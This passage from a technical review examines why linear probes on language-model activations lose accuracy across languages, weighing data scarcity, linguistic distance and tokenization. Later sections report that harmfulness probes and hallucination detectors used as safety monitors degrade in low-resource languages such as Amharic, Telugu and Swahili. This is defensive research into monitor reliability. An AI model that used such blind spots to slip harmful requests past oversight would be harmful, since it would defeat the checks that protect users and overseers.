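Fujinuma, Boyd-Graber and Kann (2022), in *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual*, trained small models from scratch on up to ten languages, with about 200 megabytes of text in each. They then trained the models to label parts of speech in English and tested them on 29 languages, including 17 that were absent from pretraining. A regression on the results gave these coefficients:

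| Feature shared with a pretraining language | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 0.061 | < 0.001 |
| Language family | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Phonology | 0.021 | < 0.001 |
| Syntax | 0.001 | 0.905 |

Accuracy was about six percentage points higher when a pretraining language used the same script as the target language, while syntactic similarity made almost no difference. This supports a broad notion of linguistic distance, but not grammatical difference as the mechanism. It may not support distance at all, because a model that has never trained on a script lacks data on its characters. For example, adding Russian raised accuracy on Bulgarian by 31.2%, but it gave the models both their first Cyrillic text and a close relative of Bulgarian. The regression also measures similarity to any of the pretraining languages, not specifically to English.

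A later study, *Identifying the Correlation Between Language Distance and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023), did find a link with syntax. The researchers trained multilingual BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), with a separate version for each of 15 languages, and tested each version on the other languages. The correlation between accuracy and syntactic distance was −0.32 across all language pairs, but −0.74 when English was the only training language. The English correlation may be stronger partly because languages far from English tend to have less text, whereas languages far from Thai or Urdu often have more. The analysis did not control for each language's share of the data.

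*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (September 2026) analysed results from ATLAS, a set of experiments that measured how far training text in one language helps a model in another. The analysis covered 24 of the ATLAS languages, or 552 ordered pairs. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 387 typological features from the Grambank and WALS databases. They held out every pair involving one language, predicted the scores for those pairs, and repeated this for each language. The typological features explained 49% of the variance in the held-out scores. A second forest, which used only script, family, genus (a narrower grouping within a family), region and the size of each language's Wikipedia, explained 37.5%.

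That lead nearly disappeared when the researchers chose the settings of both forests without using the hidden pairs. The correlations between predicted and actual transfer were then 0.580 for typology and 0.571 for the other features. A simple regression on overall typological similarity made predictions for the hidden pairs that had a correlation of only 0.04 with the actual scores. The typology forest, by contrast, received a full profile of each language, which can identify the language. It could therefore learn from the other pairs that a certain language is a good source, for whatever reason, including the quality of its training text. When both languages in a pair were new to the forest, the correlation between its predictions and the actual scores fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

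Differences in script again had the strongest correlation with poor transfer (0.33), followed by differences in typology (0.27), language family (0.23) and geography (0.17). These correlations are too similar, and the measures too closely related to one another, to establish script as the cause.

### Japanese with as much data as Spanish

*Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026) comes close to holding each language's share of the training data constant. It uses Tiny Aya Global, whose training data is 1.7% Spanish, 1.6% Dutch and 1.8% Japanese. If share were all that mattered, the probes should perform similarly in all three languages. They classified 9,840 sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither, using English originals and translations into each language. Entailment depends on meaning, so one might expect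 differences in grammar to matter less than they do for grammatical agreement.

The probes worked about equally well when each was tested on its own language. At the last layer, their F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false labels, were 0.88 for English, 0.86 for Spanish and Dutch, and 0.85 for Japanese. But their weights differed, especially between Japanese and the other languages. In the middle layers, where similarity was highest, the probes for English, Spanish and Dutch had cosines of around 0.7 to 0.8 with one another, compared with about 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. The distance explanation predicts this combination of high scores within each language and different probe directions.

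In Tiny Aya, the scores of probes transferred directly to another language varied erratically from layer to layer and were often worse than always guessing the most common label. This happened for all the languages, not just Japanese. Two extra passes of training on the target language changed the weights very little but recovered much of the lost performance. Japanese still lagged in the late layers, but the gap narrowed or disappeared in some earlier ones.

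The pattern was clearer in Olmo 3 7B, a model trained almost entirely on English. Probes trained on the other languages failed on Japanese at every depth, yet Japanese-trained probes worked well on the other languages in the middle layers. Typological distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot produce this asymmetry by itself. Ramos Fernandez suggests that the English, Spanish and Dutch probes partly use surface features that those languages share, such as script and related words. A Japanese probe cannot use these cues and must use a signal common to all four languages. The invented example at the start of this section gives a similar result if the other language has only the shared difference and no cue of its own. A probe trained on that language would score 0.92 on English, while the English-derived probe would score 0.84 on that language.

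Other details fit less well. In Olmo, English-derived probes did better on Spanish than on Dutch, although Dutch is more closely related to English. The Japanese sentences also had new labels, 86.6% of which matched the originals. Most results changed little when the original labels were used, but Olmo's Japanese-trained probes transferred less well, which weakens the asymmetry.

Japanese is the only distant language in the study and the only one with a different script, so the results cannot separate the effect of script from that of grammar. Even with equal data shares, Japanese may have less useful text, because Spanish and Dutch can benefit from text in their close relatives, while Japanese has no close relatives among the world's major languages.

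## The case that tokenization carries the effect

A third account is that splitting text into many small tokens itself weakens the activations that the probe reads. Scarce training data, some scripts and rich morphology can all raise a language's tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Scarcity and linguistic distance would then be two causes of poor tokenization rather than rival explanations for the probe's failure.

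If tokenization carries the effect, an English-derived probe should lose less accuracy on Telugu when the model is retrained on the same text with a tokenizer that splits Telugu into fewer pieces.

### How a language ends up in small pieces

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full, often at around 128,000 tokens. In a mostly English sample, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". A language that makes up a thousandth of the sample rarely contains the most frequent pair, so it gets few merges and its words stay in fragments.

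Script makes this worse. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores an unaccented Latin letter in one byte and a character of any non-Latin script in two or more. A Khmer character takes three, so the algorithm must use merges to build Khmer characters before it can build words.

Rich morphology has a similar effect. Turkish adds separate endings for plural and case to a noun, and a single root may have millions of forms, most of them too rare to have their own token. One example in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) is a tokenizer that splits the Croatian word "suučesnika", a form of "accomplice", into "su", "u", "če", "s" and "nika". The grammatical ending "-a" stays attached to a piece of the stem.

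For the prompts that Balani and Panda translated, Qwen's tokenizer produced 1.07 tokens in Mandarin and 8.19 in Telugu for each word of the English original. English itself usually takes little more than one token per word. A ten-word English request would therefore become about 11 tokens in Mandarin and 82 in Telugu.

Rarity alone does not explain these differences. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages, and compared tokenizers with equal amounts of text and vocabularies of equal size. The number of tokens needed for translations of the same sentences still varied widely. One reason is that most tokenizers never merge across a space, which puts languages with many short words at a disadvantage. Dropping that rule shrank the differences substantially.

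They also avoided fertility as a measure, because languages put different amounts of content into a word. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut expresses "They wanted to catch a walrus" in one word. If a tokenizer split that word into six tokens, its fertility would be 6, even though the English sentence also has six words. A regression that controls for fertility therefore also partly controls for morphology.

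### Byte premiums

Script also distorts comparisons of how much text a model has had. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it takes to express some content, divided by the number that English takes for the same content. It is the product of two ratios:

byte premium = (bytes per character, relative to English) × (characters needed, relative to English)

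Chinese has a high first ratio but a low second ratio, because each character carries more content. The product is 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. A study that uses the same number of megabytes for every language therefore includes about a fifth as much content in Burmese as in English, and may attribute the result to Burmese script or grammar. Common Crawl's language shares count pages, so the premium does not directly affect them.

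Arnett and Bergen used this correction to re-examine the common finding that models do worse on agglutinative languages than on fusional ones. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, tend to use a separate ending for each grammatical feature, while fusional languages, such as English, tend to pack several features into one ending. The researchers found the gap in 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages, even after controlling for the number of training tokens.

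Badly placed cuts did not explain the gap. Tokenizers split agglutinative words at a true boundary between stem and ending more often than fusional words (66% against 53%). Agglutinative text took 3.5% more tokens, but token count did not predict how well a model performed. The gap was no longer statistically significant with the Goldfish models, whose developers had adjusted each language's training text for its byte premium. These are the same models that formed similar representations for Swahili and English when given equal amounts of data.

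Arnett and Bergen conclude that differences in the amount of data, not morphology, explain the gap. That favours scarcity over both linguistic distance and tokenization, but their use of perplexity to score the models weakens the conclusion. Perplexity is lower when a model gives each token a higher probability on average. Yang, Wilcox and Arnett (2026) found in *Apples to Apples?* that it also falls as a tokenizer produces more tokens (ρ = −0.93), even if the model predicts the text no better.

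If a model assigns a text the same total probability but the text is split into 3.5% more tokens, a perplexity of 133 drops to about 113. The Goldfish models averaged 133 for fusional languages and 144 for agglutinative ones, so a fairer measure might well restore the gap. The same bias could have hidden any harm from the extra tokens.

### What fragments could do to a probe

A probe that reads only the last token depends on attention to bring information from the rest of the text to that position. If the tokenizer splits a word into five pieces, the model must first combine them, which may take several layers. At a given layer, the model may therefore have processed an English sentence further than its Telugu translation, and the Telugu activations would differ from those an English-derived probe was fitted on. The last token may also be a word fragment, such as "nika". Wrapping the prompt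 in a chat template, as Balani and Panda did, avoids this second problem because the text ends with the same template tokens in every language.

Some evidence fits this explanation. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, a 2021 study of probes for word-level properties, found that the choice between reading a word's first or last piece matters more in morphologically rich languages than in English. The difference was larger in lower layers, as one would expect if models assemble words gradually. *Perturbation* (2026) found that transfer between words of the same morphological class was strongest when both words were single tokens.

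Splitting words into fragments need not destroy information. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared mT5, which uses ordinary tokens, with ByT5, which receives every word as separate bytes. Morphology probes that read a word's last piece scored 82.6% in mT5 and 82.9% in ByT5. These probes were small neural networks, which can use patterns that a linear probe would miss.

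A probe that averages over all tokens faces a different problem. Suppose that k of a text's n tokens carry the concept, each shifting the activation by δ along the probe's direction, and that every token adds independent noise with standard deviation σ. The average then shifts by kδ/n, with noise of σ/√n, so the two classes lie

d = kδ / (σ√n)

standard deviations apart. If two tokens carry the concept and the text grows from 10 tokens to 40, the shift falls to a quarter of its size and the separation halves. But if every fragment of a word carries the concept, k grows along with n. The shift then stays the same and the separation doubles. Whether fragments hurt an averaging probe thus depends on how the model spreads a word's meaning over them.

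Yoo and colleagues, who averaged over tokens, suggested that this kind of dilution could shorten a direction and lower its cosine with English. Shortening follows more directly from dilution, but fertility did not significantly affect the length of their directions once they controlled for data share.

### Reproducible directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second sample of text would give the same direction. They studied AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three sizes of Gemma 4. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, and each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. Local authors wrote the Hausa and Yoruba messages without seeing the English ones.

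The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to test it. They divided the fifteen into two groups, computed a difference-of-means direction from each and took the cosine between the two directions. The average over 100 such divisions is the split-half agreement, which is 1 for a perfectly reproducible direction and about 0 for an arbitrary one. They excluded layers where the direction overlapped too much with one for sentence length. The ranges across models were:

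| | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.14 | 1.78–2.03 | 2.57–2.95 |
| Agreement, last token | 0.74–0.87 | 0.59–0.76 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Agreement, average over tokens | 0.46–0.79 | 0.42–0.61 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Probe accuracy, last token | 0.97–1.00 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.63–0.74 |

The averaged Yoruba figures cover three models, because AfroLlama had no layer that passed the length check. With the last token, English came first and Yoruba last in all 77 complete comparisons across different choices of topics. With averaging, that order held in 56 of 65.

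If the trouble with Yoruba were mainly that its last token is a fragment, averaging over tokens should help. Averaging raised agreement in two of the three models and lowered it in the third, but none of the differences was clearly different from zero. For English and Hausa, it lowered agreement in every model. But *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaged vectors when steering a model with language directions, and *DEPART* (2026) calls the last token unstable on short sentences. Changing a probe's reading position after fitting can also worsen its results. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted on the last token always did worse when researchers scored every token and kept the highest score.

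Said and colleagues fitted each direction and probe within a single language, so their results do not measure transfer loss. An English-derived probe would use the stable English direction but would still have to classify Yoruba messages. The low accuracy of probes fitted within Yoruba suggests that sentiment in Yoruba is hard to read with any linear probe.

The results also matter for studies that compare directions between languages. In the largest Gemma model, agreement was 0.804 for English and 0.185 for Yoruba. Using all fifteen topics instead of half raises the estimated reliability from r to 2r/(1 + r), or 0.89 and 0.31. If the two languages shared the same underlying direction and the errors were independent, the expected cosine between the two estimates would still be only √(0.89 × 0.31), or about 0.53. Logistic-regression probe weights were even less reproducible, with last-token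 agreement of 0.40 to 0.68 in English. With samples this small, noise could lower the similarity of probe weights even between well-resourced languages.

Fertility rises as agreement falls, but data from three languages cannot show that one causes the other. Said and colleagues make no causal claim and point out that fertility also varies with training exposure and language family. Their data suggest that something besides the tokenizer matters. In the largest Gemma model, using the same tokenizer throughout, last-token agreement for Yoruba was 0.19 on native text, 0.15 on human translations from English and 0.45 on machine translations. Machine-translated Yoruba scored higher than native Yoruba in all four models, perhaps because it is more uniform.

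### Changing only the tokenizer

Correlations between fertility and poor performance are easy to find. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared fertility with the accuracy of ten models on questions in 16 African languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and 12 of the slopes were significant after correction for multiple tests. The study did not separate the effect of fertility from that of the amount of training data.

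Comparing tokenizers within a single language holds linguistic distance constant. *LAMB* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.94 between fertility and part-of-speech tagging accuracy across 12 tokenizers on Latin. But these tokenizers belonged to models with different training data. The paper's own model had the highest fertility of any Latin-specific model and also the highest scores, and it was trained on a different corpus from its tokenizer.

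Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, also held the training data fixed. They built 54 tokenizers and trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model with each, using the same mixture of text in 31 languages and the same number of training tokens. They did not test probes. Their main outcome was bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's predictions, divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better.

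Changing the tokenizer changed every language's scores by more than the random variation between training runs, and the effect was larger for languages with less training text. The spread of a language's scores across the 54 tokenizers had a correlation of −0.52 with its share of the training data, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not mark word boundaries. Scores in languages with a small share also varied more between training runs with the same tokenizer, which may explain some of this correlation.

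Script is again hard to separate from data share. Across all 31 languages, using a non-Latin script explained 17% of the variation in spread and the logarithm of data share explained 8%, but neither result was stable when the researchers changed the analysis. Bits per byte also favours languages that need more bytes for the same sentence. The Chinese test sentences averaged 124 bytes, against 159 for their German translations and 356 for the Bengali ones. Chinese had the largest spread per byte, but Bengali and Tamil, the two languages with the least data by the researchers' ranking, had the largest spread per sentence.

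Meister and colleagues then varied the text used to train the tokenizer. Leaving a language out made the model worse at that language in all 31 cases, partly because the model then trained on less text in it. A tokenizer not trained on a language usually splits it into more tokens, so a fixed number of training tokens covers less text, typically 18% less. Poor tokenization can thus make a language scarcer in training than its share of the data suggests.

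Giving rare languages more of the tokenizer's training text did not help them. When 30 languages received equal weight, the 15 with the smallest original weights did worse on average in all five comparisons. In a more extreme test, the languages with the least model training text received the most tokenizer training text. Tamil, which received the most, had the largest rise in bits per byte (0.267). That rise was about half as large (0.14) when the model saw no document more than once.

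Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little text in these languages to learn good vectors for the extra tokens. A long token is useful only if it appears often enough in the training data for the model to learn what it means, so a tokenizer with larger pieces for Telugu might not make an English-derived probe work unless the model also trained on more Telugu.

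## Whether the loss lies in the model or in the probe

Scarce training data, linguistic distance and tokenization all concern how a model represents a language. But an English-derived probe can also score badly because of a misplaced threshold or faulty test sentences, which may have little to do with the representation. Before comparing causes, researchers need to know whether the representation, the threshold or the test sentences were at fault in each language.

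### Four possible faults

A poor transfer score can come from four faults, and a different measurement isolates each one:

| Fault | Measurement | Result if this is the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is not readable in the target language | Train and test a probe on that language | The within-language score is also near chance |
| The concept lies along another direction | Compare the AUROC of the within-language probe with that of the English-derived one | High within the language, low after transfer |
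| The threshold has shifted | Compare accuracy with AUROC, or reset the threshold with a few target-language examples | AUROC is high, and accuracy recovers after the reset |
| The test data are poor | Retest on sentences that native speakers wrote or checked | Both the within-language and the transfer scores rise |

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues give an example in which right and wrong answers are separable in both English and Urdu, but Urdu needs a different classifier. Suppose a model's wrong answers in English lie around −5 on some axis and its right answers around +5, with a standard deviation of 1. In Urdu, the wrong answers lie around +10 and the right ones around −10. A probe trained in either language is almost perfect in that language, but the English-derived probe misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer, with an AUROC close to 0.

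If only the threshold has shifted, subtracting each language's average activation can correct it without labels, provided the two classes are about equally common in each language. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026), which studies speech models, includes this step. It also compares probes trained on one language, on all languages, and on all languages except the one tested. If a probe trained on all the other languages works on the excluded language, the languages have a direction in common, even if a probe trained on English alone does not find it.

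A probe may score poorly within a language because it reads the wrong layer or token position, even though the concept is readable elsewhere in the model. To guard against this, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in four languages, tested every combination of layer and token position and kept the one with the best within-language accuracy for each model. Probes in the middle layers detected negation perfectly within each language, and most transferred well to the others.

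Poor test data are the hardest fault to isolate because bad translations and wrong labels also lower the score of a probe trained and tested in the same language. The results then look the same as when a probe cannot read the concept in that language.

### Agreement probes that fail in their own language

In Rahbar's seventeen languages, transfer accuracy falls with syntactic distance (r = −0.66), but so does the probes' within-language accuracy (r = −0.74, using each language's average distance from the other sixteen). This weakens the first correlation as evidence for distance. Within-language accuracy averages 0.73 and reaches 0.90 in Finnish, but the probes for Arabic (0.497), Turkish (0.493), Urdu (0.433) and Hindi (0.375) score at or below chance even in the language they were trained on.

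If a probe trained on Hindi cannot detect agreement errors in Hindi, it has nothing to transfer to Italian. One of these four languages is the source or target in 116 of the 272 ordered pairs (the source in 64 and only the target in 52). Without those pairs, the correlation between transfer and distance weakens to −0.47, and the variance explained by distance falls from 43% to 22%. The 95% interval for the weaker correlation includes zero, running from −0.77 to +0.18, but a test that permutes the languages still rejects a correlation of zero.

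The weaker correlation without the four languages whose probes failed doesn't establish that those failures produced half of the apparent effect of distance. These languages are also the first, third, fourth and fifth most distant in the sample. Removing them narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even if every probe works, just as height predicts weight less well among people of similar height.

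Rahbar looked for other sets of four languages whose removal would narrow the range as much and found only three among the 2,380 possible sets. Removing each set in turn gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. The published distances imply that each set contains Turkish, Basque and two of Urdu, Hindi and Arabic. Three of the four failed languages are therefore in every set, so none of the sets isolates the effect of narrowing the range. Rahbar concludes that this sample cannot separate the effect of distance from that of unreliable probes.

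### Why the four probes failed

Differences in the number of training examples do not explain why some probes failed. Rahbar trained sixteen of the seventeen probes on 180 sentence pairs each, and the Basque probe still scored 0.755 with only 163. However, 180 pairs may be enough for some languages and not for others.

This controls for the probe's training data, not for the model's. XGLM's developers drew its training text from Common Crawl in 30 languages, as *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes. The model card, *xglm 1.7B*, lists the number of tokens in each language, along with its share of training after the developers gave rarer languages extra weight. These are the figures for seven of Rahbar's languages:

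| Language | Within-language accuracy | Tokens (billions) | Weighted share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.493 | 12.4 | 1.0% |
| Arabic | 0.497 | 12.2 | 1.0% |
| Hindi | 0.375 | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| Urdu | 0.433 | 1.4 | 0.6% |
| Bulgarian | at least 0.75 | 9.7 | 3.9% |
| Catalan | at least 0.75 | 7.1 | 2.9% |
| Estonian | at least 0.75 | 3.3 | 1.3% |

Scarcity measured by token count does not explain the failures, because Turkish and Arabic have more text than any of the three languages whose probes worked. The weighted shares fit the scarcity explanation better because they move Bulgarian and Catalan well ahead. But the Estonian probe worked even though Estonian has about the same weighted share as Hindi.

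Basque and German are exceptions to both explanations. Basque has fewer tokens than Urdu and is the second most distant language in the sample, yet its probe worked. German has plenty of text and is close to English, but its score of between 0.60 and 0.65 is the lowest of the thirteen that beat chance.

The test sentences may also have contributed. They come from *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages that a program generated from annotated text. The pairs cover agreement in number, person and gender, and the mix varies by language. A probe may therefore have to learn several kinds of error from 180 examples in one language and fewer kinds in another. The collection is heavily skewed towards Indo-European languages, partly because these types of agreement are more common in them.

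Rahbar also tested whether the directions affected the model's output by adding each one to the activations while the model processed sentences in the other languages. On average, the directions from all seventeen languages strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence more than random directions of the same length did. The Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic directions therefore captured something about agreement, even though their probes classified no better than chance. This suggests that those probes failed at least partly because of how they were applied to the activations. Rahbar used only one layer and the verb's token, both chosen in advance, and another layer or token might give working probes. However, the random directions matched the real ones only in length, so a stricter control might reduce the difference.

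### What a score below chance means

With about 120 test items, a probe that has learned nothing should usually score between 0.41 and 0.59. Hindi's score of 0.375 is 2.7 standard errors below 0.5, while Urdu, Turkish and Arabic are all within that range.

A probe can score below chance if it has learned a cue that points the other way in the test set. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports an extreme case with a published probe for true and false statements in English. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the probe scored 0.07 in Llama-2-13B on statements that one number is smaller than another. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.00 on the same test. The size of the first number is one cue that would produce this reversal, because true "larger than" statements begin with the larger number and true "smaller than" statements begin with the smaller one.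 When the training data included both kinds of statement, the probe scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier scored 0.49.

Hindi differs because the training and test pairs come from the same set. Rahbar suspects inverted labels or a wrongly located verb, since Hindi puts the verb last. Neither fully explains the result. If every label were inverted, the probe would learn the inverted labels and match them in the test, so the inversion would have to affect only some pairs. If the probe read a token before the verb, the two sentences in a pair would have identical activations and the score would be about 0.5.

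Random splitting can also push a score slightly below chance. Suppose the singular verb is correct in 150 of 300 pairs, and 95 of those 150 land among the 180 training pairs. A probe that finds no better cue may learn to treat singular verbs as correct. Only 55 of the 120 test pairs fit that rule, so the probe would score 0.46. The average shortfall from one such cue would be about 0.03, too little to explain the Hindi score by itself. Whatever the cause, removing Hindi from the full sample changes the correlations by less than 0.01.

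### Harmfulness probes and a shifted threshold

Aziz and colleagues found a different pattern for harmfulness. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, including six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language. A direction pooled from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst case.

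Harmful prompts scored lower in these six languages, so a threshold set on high-resource data missed many of them. Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold with a few labelled prompts from the target language. One or two harmful and one or two harmless prompts were often enough to improve the classification. With so few prompts, resetting the threshold usually worked better than using them to estimate a new direction. We would expect this if the best threshold had shifted but the direction was still roughly right.

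The models differed considerably, though. In one comparison, Aziz and colleagues averaged F1 over the six languages and over different numbers of target-language examples, including none. With one dimension, F1 was 0.87 in Gemma, 0.78 in Qwen and 0.68 in Llama. With ten, it was 0.90, 0.82 and 0.72. A classifier that labelled every test prompt harmful would have an F1 of about 0.70, so Llama's scores are weak despite the AUROC.

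Aziz and colleagues also tried calibrating on one low-resource language and testing on another. In Gemma this worked almost as well as calibrating on the test language (F1 of 0.908 versus 0.912). The gap was larger in Qwen (0.792 versus 0.843) and larger still in Llama (0.628 versus 0.804). The languages in the pairs that worked well did not consistently share a family or script. This does not support linguistic distance as the explanation, but six languages are too few to rule it out.

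Google Translate produced the prompts for most of the languages. When they were translated back into English, their similarity in meaning to the originals was 88 to 96 out of 100 for the low-resource languages and 93 to 98 for the high-resource ones. This check does not measure whether the translations sound natural.

### Hard negatives

The harmless prompts in that study were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They differ from harmful requests in topic and wording, so a probe could separate the two groups without detecting harm. Balani and Panda therefore compared these "easy negatives" with hard negatives, harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

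Their hard condition used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 harmful counterparts. (The paper describes both groups as safe requests at one point, presumably by mistake.) A classifier that saw only the length of a prompt had an AUROC of 0.69 in the easy condition and 0.53 in the hard one. Balani and Panda trained a logistic-regression probe on the English prompts in each condition and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. Higher chrF scores mean that translating a prompt back into English gave a text closer to the original:

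| Language | Tier | chrF | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya-Expanse-8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100.0 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
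| Hindi | medium | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

In Qwen, the mean drop from the easy to the hard condition was 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. These drops compare two scores in the same language, so they are not transfer losses. But the transfer loss from English with hard negatives is similar, averaging 0.015, 0.039 and 0.284 in the three tiers.

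Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness degrades in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues missed this because they used easy negatives. Their results do show that a high score with easy negatives does not establish that a model recognises harm in Amharic. A shifted threshold cannot explain the drop in AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. But Balani and Panda did not train a separate probe on each language, so they cannot tell whether harmfulness is unreadable in Amharic or lies along a different direction than in English.

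The two conditions differ in more than their negatives. The probes were trained on harmful prompts from different datasets. Balani and Panda also chose the layer where each probe worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard ones. Some of the drop could be due to reading a later layer, where the languages may have less in common.

It is also unclear how well XSTest removes surface cues. Schwarz (2026), whom Balani and Panda cite, matched harmful and harmless English prompts in topic and form, and a probe's AUROC fell from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69. The English probe still scored 0.997 on XSTest, so it may have used English wording that is lost in translation. Training a classifier on wording alone, as *How High Is 0.6?* does, would test for this better than checking length.

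### Translation quality and fertility in nine languages

Poor translation is another possible explanation for the drop. In Qwen, the drop correlated with chrF at −0.75 across the nine languages, but without Amharic the correlation weakened to −0.46 and was no longer significant. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have chrF scores of about 68, yet their drops were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019.

Balani and Panda then calculated partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing the linear effect of others:

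| Correlation with the drop | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF | 0.695 (p = 0.038) | 0.709 (p = 0.032) |
| Fertility, no controls | 0.592 (p = 0.093) | 0.720 (p = 0.029) |
| Resource tier, controlling for chrF and fertility | 0.280 (p = 0.465) | 0.419 (p = 0.261) |
| Fertility, controlling for chrF and tier | 0.558 (p = 0.118) | 0.547 (p = 0.128) |

The published p-values for the partial correlations do not seem to account for the control variables. With that correction, the two in the first row rise to about 0.056 and 0.049. The estimates are also very uncertain, with only nine languages and two controls. The tier correlation of 0.280 has an approximate 95% interval of −0.60 to 0.85, and the fertility correlation of 0.558 has one of −0.34 to 0.92. The data are therefore compatible with either variable having a large effect or no effect. Hindi is evidence against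 fertility as the only cause, because Qwen's tokenizer splits it about as finely as Amharic (5.34 and 5.16 tokens per English word), yet its AUROC with hard negatives was 0.931, compared with 0.561 for Amharic.

chrF may also miss the translation errors that matter most here. A harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process relies on an English idiom. A literal translation could sound like a question about killing, or make no sense, and still produce the original English when translated back. Moreover, the tiers reflect the training data of NLLB-200, the translation model, rather than that of Qwen or Aya. A language's tier could therefore predict such errors even after controlling for chrF. Prompts written by native speakers, with a within-language probe to compare, would help to settle the dispute.

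### Hallucination detectors

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained both within-language and English-derived probes to predict whether a model's answer to a factual question is wrong. Each probe is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, and its input is the model's last-layer activations at the first token of the answer. The researchers tested four Mistral and Llama models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

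One dataset asks for the capitals of countries, counties and other places. The models' own accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, but the detectors held up much better when trained on the test language. For the version that reads the output of the attention block, the within-language AUROC was 0.80 in English, and the average results in the other languages were:

| Language | Within-language AUROC | AUROC when trained on English | Loss also present within the language | Loss due to fitting on English |
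|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Datta and colleagues report a loss of 19% to 34% from training on English instead of the test language, but they divide by the lower of the two scores. As a share of the within-language score, the loss is 16% to 26%. Training on English accounts for 62% to 67% of the total transfer loss in each of the four languages. The signal is therefore still mostly readable, but the English-derived detector misses it.

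Neither scarce training data nor linguistic distance predicts the results for German. On questions about which country a place is in, the German AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when the detector was trained on English. This drop (0.26) was larger than those for Hindi (0.18), Bengali (0.21) and Urdu (0.22). Scoring errors may have affected some of these results. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check of questions about capitals, this rule was correct for 90% of English answers but only 80% to 82% of answers in the other languages.

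Training the probe on all five languages together brought the scores for capitals back to between 0.67 and 0.72. This does not prove that the languages share a direction, because a neural network probe can learn a different rule for each language. Leaving the test language out of the training data, as *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* does, would have distinguished a shared direction from separate rules.

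The choice of layer may account for some of the loss. The model uses its last layer to predict the next token, which for a question about capitals is usually in the test language's script. On multiple-choice science questions, where the answer begins with a letter from A to D in every language, the loss from training on English was only 0.03 in German, 0.07 in Hindi and 0.02 in Bengali.

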